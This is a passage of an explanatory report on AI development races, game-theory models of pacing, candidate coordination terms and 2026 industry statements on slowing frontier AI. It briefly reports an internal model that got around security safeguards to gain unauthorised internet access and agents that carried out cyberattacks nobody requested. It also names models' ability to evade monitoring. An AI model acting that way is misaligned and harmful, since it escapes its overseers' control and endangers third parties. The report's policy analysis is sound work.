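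The firms must also start close enough to the threshold. Firms already above it have to bear the risk while they pause for safety to catch up, which is not worth it if the wait is long. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, two level firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.07 units of time. If one firm is ahead, a pause requires it to let the other draw level, and the leader will race on instead when safety is far behind. Under this theory, firms are therefore unlikely to pause once capabilities have moved well beyond what anyone can make safe.

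### How long can a deviation stay hidden?

So far, each firm could see the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays secret for a fixed lag, L, until the firm deploys the model. The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. A firm that switches from pacing to racing therefore has L units of time before the other reacts. By then it leads by (1 − g)L, and the rival can never close that gap because both firms will be racing at the same top speed.

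With a constant hazard, the value of this deviation is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) × ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

The first term is the profit the firm earns while its rival is still pacing. The second is what it earns once the rival is racing too, and the factor in front is the lasting benefit of the lead. The longer the lag, the larger B(L) becomes. Proposition 4 in the paper compares it with the value of pacing:

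- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag, however short.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing if, and only if, the lag is no longer than L*. This is the lag at which B(L*) equals the value of pacing.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing at any lag.

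Racing by both firms also remains an equilibrium at every lag and level of hazard. If each firm expects the other to race, neither can make itself safer by slowing down alone. So even a very large danger makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

In the example, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times the current rate of profit. Setting B(L*) equal to 0.4 and solving gives

L* = −ln[0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ)]/(1.5 + λ)

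| Hazard above safety | Chance of disaster in one unit of racing | Longest tolerable lag, L* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 39% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 42% | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.61 |
| 1.00 or more | 63% or more | unlimited |

The lags are in the model's units of time, which can't be converted well to months or years. If one unit were a year, the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.7 would be about ten weeks, but firms with r = 3 would value a dollar due in a year at only five cents. If one unit were 30 years, the discount rate would be a normal 10% a year and the tolerable lag about six years, but the profits of two racing firms would grow by only about 3% a year. The model can't combine very fast growth with a normal discount rate, because the value of racing without a disaster is finite only if r exceeds α − β.

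Pacing can survive much more secrecy when firms believe racing is more dangerous. As the hazard rises by about two-thirds, from 0.55 to 0.9, the tolerable lag becomes nearly 15 times as long. This pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

Two of the assumptions about secrecy are doubtful for AI, and relaxing them has opposite effects. The first is that a hidden model is harmless until the firm deploys it. If internal use were also dangerous, a firm that secretly raced would face the danger before it earned anything, so it would have less reason to race. The second is that the top speed is fixed, but AI developers use their internal models to speed up their own research. A hidden lead could therefore grow faster the longer it lasted, which would shorten L*.

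Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an *embedded evaluator*, an independent assessor with employee-like access to the company, and give the research organisation METR as an example. Such monitoring would help only in the middle range of danger, since it cannot sustain pacing when firms would rather race together.

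### Who stops first?

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two firms might fail to stop when both would rather do so.

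In this model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. As before, only the leading firm's capability affects the risk.

If each firm instantly sees when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the proportional gain in profit from a little more development no longer exceeds the hazard, even for a firm that takes its rival's capability as fixed. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will have no reason to continue.

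If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the rival keeps developing in the meantime. The firm that stopped falls further behind and still faces the risk of disaster. With long enough delays, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In the paper's main example, where each firm would be willing to stop immediately if the other did, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 of the model's time units.

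Shorter delays rule out an endless race in that example, but each firm is still tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Both may then wait for the other to stop, and the technology advances beyond the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. As monitoring gets faster, this expected overshoot shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the average delay. The relevant delay is the time it takes to detect that a rival has stopped. This may well be longer than the time it takes to detect that a rival has sped up, because the *Airtours* judges thought a decision to cut back was harder to recognise than a decision to expand.

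Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops under any circumstances. Willing firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop at the same moment without waiting for proof, or one can stop first in the hope that the other will follow. The outcome depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is willing:

- With low trust, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
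- With medium trust, two willing firms may stop at once, but they may also race forever, because neither would go first.
- With high trust, a firm would go first if its rival seemed likely to hold out. Stopping at once is still possible, and the chance that two willing firms race forever shrinks with the square of the odds that a firm is willing.

In the paper's example with an average delay of two units, the boundaries are at about a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is willing. They are this low because the example assumes a very dangerous race, in which stopping together is worth ten times the current rate of profit and racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times.

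Faster monitoring encourages a firm to stop first, because its rival will learn of it and follow sooner. But it also undermines simultaneous stopping, because a firm loses little by racing on until it can check that the other has stopped. Suppose each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If firms take an average of three units of time to learn that a rival has stopped, they can stop together. If better monitoring cuts that delay to one unit, checking first becomes too tempting while going first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Some restraint becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, though only for firms with little trust in each other.

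This result assumes that firms stop permanently and that the danger ends when they do. Real developers can resume, and Fudenberg and Koh note that a threat to resume could support earlier stopping but could also sustain a longer race. They also consider a risk that persists after development ends, at a level set by the highest capability reached. Firms are then restrained by how fast the risk is growing rather than how high it is. If the risk is uniformly higher at every level of capability, firms race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. A persistent risk seems at least as realistic for AI, since companies that stop training new models will probably keep running the old ones. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* avoids the problem by assuming that safety research eventually removes the risk.

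### Can knowing more about rivals make a race more dangerous?

In an older model, information is harmful for a different reason. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, the project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. Unlike pure profit-seekers, the teams also have a level of *enmity*, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

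With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. Two teams that know they are nearly level both cut safety to get in front. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. At low enmity, private information can be more dangerous than public information. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

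Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the result also depends on how decisive a small lead is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker team win sometimes, and a parameter m sets how strongly a lead affects the odds. In their main illustration, where enmity is high, public information is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. At that value, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and a team with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. When a lead matters less, public information makes the race safer, because a team that knows it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up.

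They also give a case in which secrecy made matters worse. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes mainly from what the information is about and when it arrives. In the older models, each side learns how strong the others are and then makes one choice. Information can't support a threat in these models because nobody has a later move in which to carry it out. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit themselves, noting that information plays a different role when the game unfolds over time and agreements are possible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn how fast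 their rivals are going and can react.

The incentive to hold back also depends on how much a small lead is worth. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a near tie is the most dangerous position when capabilities are public, because cutting safety slightly can win everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easiest when firms are tied on the threshold, because profits change gradually with the size of the lead and neither firm has to wait for the other. If AI developers believe that the first to reach some capability will win outright, the older models describe their incentives better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a competitor who is behind will use a risky technology only after drawing level with the leader, provided that the two sides are no more than moderately hostile or that the one behind has little capability.

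Telling rivals whether a developer is keeping to the common pace would be safer than telling them how good its unreleased models are. The two are hard to separate because the size of a training run is evidence of both. An embedded evaluator could in principle report only that a developer had kept to the pace, which would give rivals the information they need to respond without revealing that developers' models are nearly tied.

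Gan (2026) shows in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the pace that was best for the group. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

### More than two developers

Fudenberg and Koh's results on delay and distrust are for two firms. Only the argument that firms stop when they can all see each other perfectly extends easily to more. Distrust gets worse as the number of developers grows, because the danger continues if even one never stops. If a developer thinks each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 41%.

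Gan models how the number of developers affects the race. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research, while safety research continues at a fixed rate. A slower race gives safety research more time. But each of N developers bears only 1/N of the harm its own speed causes, and gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier. Speeding up also improves a developer's odds of winning commercial leadership, which doesn't benefit the group because one of them will win anyway.

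| Who chooses the pace | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers, separately | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, separately | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers, separately | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three developers would race at that speed. The other figures follow from those choices and are not forecasts, but they show how weakly a shared danger can restrain developers. Three developers acting for their joint benefit would accept another month's delay if it reduced the accumulated hazard by 0.0025. A developer acting alone would need a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, mostly because of the contest.

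Developers in Gan's model choose their pace once and cannot punish each other, so these results measure the temptation to race, not whether the threat of punishment could overcome it. Every developer's work is a source of danger in Gan's model, whereas only the leader's is in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Slowing down by the developer in second place therefore reduces the danger somewhat in Gan's model, but has no effect on it in Fudenberg and Koh's models unless the leader reacts.

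Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that above a certain market size, firms are trapped in a race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. They show that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed. This finding, and the failure of groups of four in laboratory experiments to collude without communicating, make the two-firm results look optimistic for an industry with four or five frontier developers.

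### When developers disagree about the danger

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know the hazard and agree on it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they also know exactly where the safety threshold is. AI developers know neither, and they disagree about the hazard.

Disagreement about the hazard could make pacing harder to sustain or rule it out. In the example, suppose one developer believes the hazard above safety is 0.9 and another believes it is 0.4. The second prefers racing together to pacing together, so the first cannot deter it by threatening to race. If the second believed the hazard was 0.55, pacing could survive, but only with a lag of up to 0.04. The first would tolerate a lag of up to 0.61, but the least worried developer's limit applies to everyone.

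Rivals would also see such a developer as the "crazy" type in *Racing to Ruin*, even though it was acting sensibly on its own estimate. Shared evidence about the danger might therefore help pacing as much as better monitoring of training runs. But evidence that the danger was smaller than the worried developers had thought could end a slow pace that all the developers had been keeping.

### Developers that want more than profit

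In these models, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the losses to society. In a small extension of their model, if a firm treats a disaster as k times as bad as losing the profits it would have earned by pacing, the hazard at which it prefers joint pacing to joint racing falls by a factor of k. In the earlier illustration, where racing added 20 percentage points a year to profit growth, a firm that cared only about profit preferred joint pacing once the hazard reached 0.2 a year. For a firm that treated disaster as ten times as bad, the threshold would be 0.02, or about a 2% chance of disaster a year.

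A shared risk of disaster probably matters more than any other change to the assumptions. The people who run AI companies would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, and some of them have said publicly that they fear one. But they may also care about who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, higher enmity always makes teams less careful, because each is more willing to risk a disaster to keep the others from succeeding. A developer that fears AI, and fears it even more in a particular rival's hands, may race harder than one that only wants to make money.

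## What exactly would the developers be coordinating on?

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, each firm chooses a single number, its speed, and everyone knows what counts as pacing or racing. Real developers have no common measure of speed. They first have to arrive separately at the same idea of what the pace is, a step that the judges in *Impala* added to the Airtours test.

### Terms that nobody has to negotiate

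Firms that meet in secret can agree on complicated terms, such as the quotas and compensation rules of the vitamin A cartel. Without negotiating, firms need a *focal point*, an option that each picks because it expects the others to pick it too. Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, at noon. The booth is no better than many other meeting places, but people expect others to think of it.

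Governments sometimes create focal points by accident. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003), Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango studied American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped their interest rates. They found that early in the decade banks often colluded tacitly by settling on the legal maximum, even where competition would have produced a lower rate.

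Focal points work much less well when they favour one side. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that players often coordinated on an obvious choice when both earned the same from it, but frequently failed when their payoffs differed only slightly. AI developers' payoffs differ by far more. A workable term for pacing should therefore be clear, refer to something measurable and place a similar burden on each developer. Even a term like this might not be enough. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, the maximum price of 100 had all these qualities, but none of the silent groups started there together.

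### A cap on training compute

A cap on the number of operations in a training run is a natural candidate, and 10^26 already stands out as a value for it. A 2023 US executive order and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, both used that number as a threshold for extra scrutiny of models. Performing that many operations would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips roughly a month. Like the interest-rate caps, it is a legal threshold that companies could adopt as their own limit without talking to one another.

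A cap on training compute would currently restrain some leading developers very little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that better methods, rather than more computation, had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Even this disclosure needed interpreting. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a later clarification that the figure covers all stages of training, and another participant pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

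A fixed compute cap would also limit capabilities less as methods improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations a year from now would produce a model that would take 6 × 10^26 today, and the same run two years from now would produce one that would take 3.6 × 10^27. Developers could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would need a common estimate of how fast methods were improving, and each sees only its own methods. The cap would also constrain the developer with the best methods least.

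Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (extremely fast progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. Such a cap would slow both the largest training runs and the search for better methods, because experiments also need compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

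A share also suits firms that don't talk, because each can apply it without knowing anyone else's total. The *Airtours* judges made the same point about stable market shares. But a company with twice the compute could still do twice the research, and someone would have to define capabilities research. Larsen and Dean also want an independent auditor to verify regular disclosures, which would take more organising than a tacit understanding allows.

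### A danger threshold

Developers could instead carry on at full speed until a model showed a dangerous ability, and then stop. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme of this kind with five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishing related research.
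3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and puts safety precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The paper describes four versions of pausing. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests models for several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing. Only the first could work as tacit coordination.

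The trigger in this scheme is an event, which suits firms that can't negotiate, because when a developer announces that its model has failed a test, its rivals know when they are supposed to stop. They know much less about what counts as failing. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important and difficult parts of the scheme to define. The threshold has to be high because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. They also leave open which models count as "similar", which could depend on size, architecture, training data or compute. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but experts could agree with this and still disagree about what "sufficiently" means.

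An episode in 2026 looked like the first half of the scheme. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. There was no visible third step. Anthropic later postponed its own training run from November to January, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

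Defining the threshold has probably become harder since 2023. METR reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Can one number stand in for capability?

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more exact threshold. Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In *pretraining* the model learns to predict text, and in *reinforcement learning* it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and is rewarded for doing them well. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage. If the model gives probability p to the word or word fragment that comes next, the loss is −ln p, and pretraining loss is the average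 of these losses over a test set. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

Pachocki suggested that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He also published OpenAI's own record. He explained that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals' positions can make a close race more dangerous.

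A limit is also difficult to choose in advance because the rate of progress can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, found that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test set fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would have been more than two years away at the old rate, but is about four months away at the new one. A developer that agreed to a limit it expected to reach in years could therefore have to stop within months.

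OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase, so rivals can't run their models on it and compare results. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki listed four difficulties, starting with comparison between companies. The others were that perplexity has no direct link to tests that companies can act on, that it misses progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could manipulate perplexity. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would score badly on ordinary text.

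Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. His first objection is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

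Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

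He proposes tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these come much closer to what the developers are worried about. But they are less suited to tacit coordination, because developers would have to choose the tests, decide how to combine the results and set a limit for each measure. That would probably take negotiation, whereas a single number is easy to settle on, though also easy to get around.

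### Waiting before release, or before reuse

A fixed delay before release is easier to understand than any capability index, and everyone can see when a product comes out. But rivals can't see when the model was ready, so they wouldn't know whether the developer had waited 90 days or nine. The delay also doesn't slow training. The developer can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, and the gap between what it has and what the public knows about widens. A release delay addresses the danger of public misuse, but if internal use is also dangerous, much of the problem remains.

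Release delays cost some companies more than others. A developer that relies on selling its newest model loses revenue at once, while one owned by a large, profitable company can afford to wait.

Amodei would prefer developers to coordinate on a wait before a significantly more capable model can help build the next one. The wait targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system helps build a better successor with less and less human involvement. He recommended 60 to 90 days but adopted only 14 for Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical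 level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half. These are upper limits, because the previous model can keep working on research during each wait.

Anthropic's commitment bars it from using "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at improving later models during the first 14 days after training. The number of days is clear, but the other terms are less clear. Safety and security research is allowed, and some of it also makes models more capable. If a developer keeps refining a model, it is unclear when training ends and the 14 days begin, and early versions may be useful before then. If "the frontier" means the best model anywhere, a developer that was catching up would never have to wait. This would make the rule more attractive to developers that are behind,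 but most of the delay would fall on the leader.

| Candidate term | Clarity | Measurability | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | High, with 10^26 already used in law | A developer can count its operations, but they are an increasingly poor guide to capability | Lightest for developers with the best methods |
| Delay before release | High, if everyone knows when the model was ready | Release dates are public, but the end of training usually isn't | Heaviest for developers that need the revenue |
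| Capability threshold | Low for danger tests, higher for loss | Tests are imprecise, and developers can manipulate loss | The leader reaches it first, but a general pause also stops those behind |
| Wait before reuse | A clear number with unclear exceptions | Depends on how a developer uses its models internally | Heaviest for the leader |

The wait before reuse seems best suited of the four to tacit coordination. It applies to the activity that worries developers most, it doesn't weaken as methods improve, and another company could adopt a wait of the same length immediately. Its main weakness is that rivals can't observe internal use, and whether embedded evaluators could make up for that is a question about monitoring.

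### From conditions to numbers

The public statements of 2026 began with conditions, when Hassabis and Amodei spoke in January of favouring a pause if every competitor paused too.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. AI could not yet design its own successor, but Anthropic thought this might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. The slowdown would therefore depend on a technical event as well as on what rivals did, but that event was hard to define.

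In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Pachocki and Kaplan signed it. The statement did not propose a pace. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Tacit coordination depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

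The signatories did not necessarily have the same slowdown in mind. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). A company could speed up from today's rate and still meet that standard.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for it. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build itself, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In the first step, companies would admit embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, governments,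 including authoritarian ones, would coordinate with each other. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported the same day that Musk and Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the call. Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The four biggest AI developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

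*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the 60-to-90-day wait), and pacing of the frontier. Pacing would use capability thresholds to hold back models whose safety had not kept up. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems could become.

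### Commitments and endorsements

Far fewer companies have limited themselves than have endorsed limits.

| Who | Commitments and steps taken | Endorsements and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait before reuse; pretraining of the next model delayed from November to at least January; a pause in general releases of new frontier models | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days; capability thresholds; coordination among companies and governments |
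| OpenAI | A delay in September in training its most powerful models; publication of its loss record | The September call; common limits on loss; evolving limits on intelligence; shared standards |
| Google DeepMind | | A pause if every competitor paused; the September call |
| Musk | | The September call |

Anthropic's steps require real sacrifices. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and rivals can't follow a rule that ends only when Anthropic is satisfied. The release pause lasts until Anthropic has better classifiers, the automated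 filters that detect misuse, and the training delay will continue beyond January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress.

OpenAI's September delay was a response to a particular failure, so other companies could reasonably see it as a repair rather than the start of a common policy. Its publication of loss data, by contrast, gave rivals something they could match, and Anthropic matched it within weeks. This is the clearest case of reciprocity in the sequence, but it involved only disclosure, and neither company slowed down as a result.

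### Do these statements supply common terms?

The statements became much more specific during the year. In July the employees wanted tools for pacing, and by December there were numbers of days and published loss curves to debate. This helps firms that need to converge without negotiating, because vague communication had little effect in Andres's experiments.

The companies have named different quantities to limit, however. Amodei wants to limit how soon a model can help build the next one, Pachocki wants to limit loss, and Altman and Brockman want to limit intelligence. A developer could comply with any one of these limits and still race ahead on the others. Even the waiting period has two values, 14 days in practice and 60 to 90 days in the proposed law, and a rival following Anthropic's example would probably choose the shorter one.

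A simpler focal point is to stop, because then nobody has to decide how much to slow down. Larsen and colleagues analyse a version in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and consider it good but inferior to other pacing proposals. Amodei, however, regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Developers would also need to settle on the level at which to stop. If each stopped at its own current level, those behind would be stuck there, but if they all stopped at the leader's level, the others could keep racing until they reached it.

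Developers' different finances make it harder for them to converge on a common waiting period. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, and they had fallen below their offer price the week before Amodei's second essay. The Straits Times attributes the gap between his recommendation and his company's 14 days partly to investor pressure. A company with large profits from other businesses would face less of that pressure. Developers may also disagree about the risk. One that expects recursive self-improvement within months could see a 90-day wait as the minimum, while one that thinks it is years away would see the same wait as giving up sales for little benefit.

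The developers might still reach common terms by following a leader, which the European Commission recognised as a form of coordination in its draft merger guidelines. Amodei describes something similar in his account of a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. By his account, this worked for practices that helped a company hire. Slowing down is more expensive, and rivals benefit most from it when they don't slow down too. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its latest Gemini model. A second developer adopting the same wait would be much better evidence of a common term than another endorsement.

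## Could rivals see whether a developer was keeping to the pace?

Whether AI developers can meet the *Airtours* monitoring condition depends on the activity being monitored. They can see a rival's products on the day of release, but they can hardly see its research methods. If Google DeepMind announced that it too would wait 14 days before using a new model for research, Anthropic would have to take its word for it, because the waiting would happen inside the company, on computers that no competitor can log in to.

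| Activity | How rivals find out | Rough detection lag | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public releases | Using the product | Hours to days | The model's full abilities, and when it was ready |
| Data centres and chip stocks | Satellite images, permits, company announcements | None, because construction comes before use | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Training runs | Announcements, leaks, the eventual product | Weeks to many months | Size, start date, whether a run has stopped |
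| Unreleased models | Risk reports, outside evaluators, leaks | Weeks to about four months | Whether the developer has something better |
| Better methods | Publications, departing staff, unexplained gains | Months, or never | Whether a gain came from a new method or more computing |

The lags are rough judgements from the events of 2025 and 2026.

### Releases

Competitors can test a new model the day it comes out. If developers were tacitly keeping to a release schedule, all of them would know within a day or so if one broke it.

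A limit on the capability of released models would be harder to check. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper bound on its abilities. The results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a little extra evidence from Anthropic, which a competitor would not have received, supported that reading.

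METR's estimates can also be too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If developers had settled on a ceiling of 24 hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the model was under it.

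### Data centres and chips

Large data centres take a long time to build and are almost impossible to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the power for servers and cooling. 100,000 of these chips could perform 10^26 operations in a month and would need about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Rivals are better placed here than the tour operators were, because they can see a data centre going up well before any training run starts in it.

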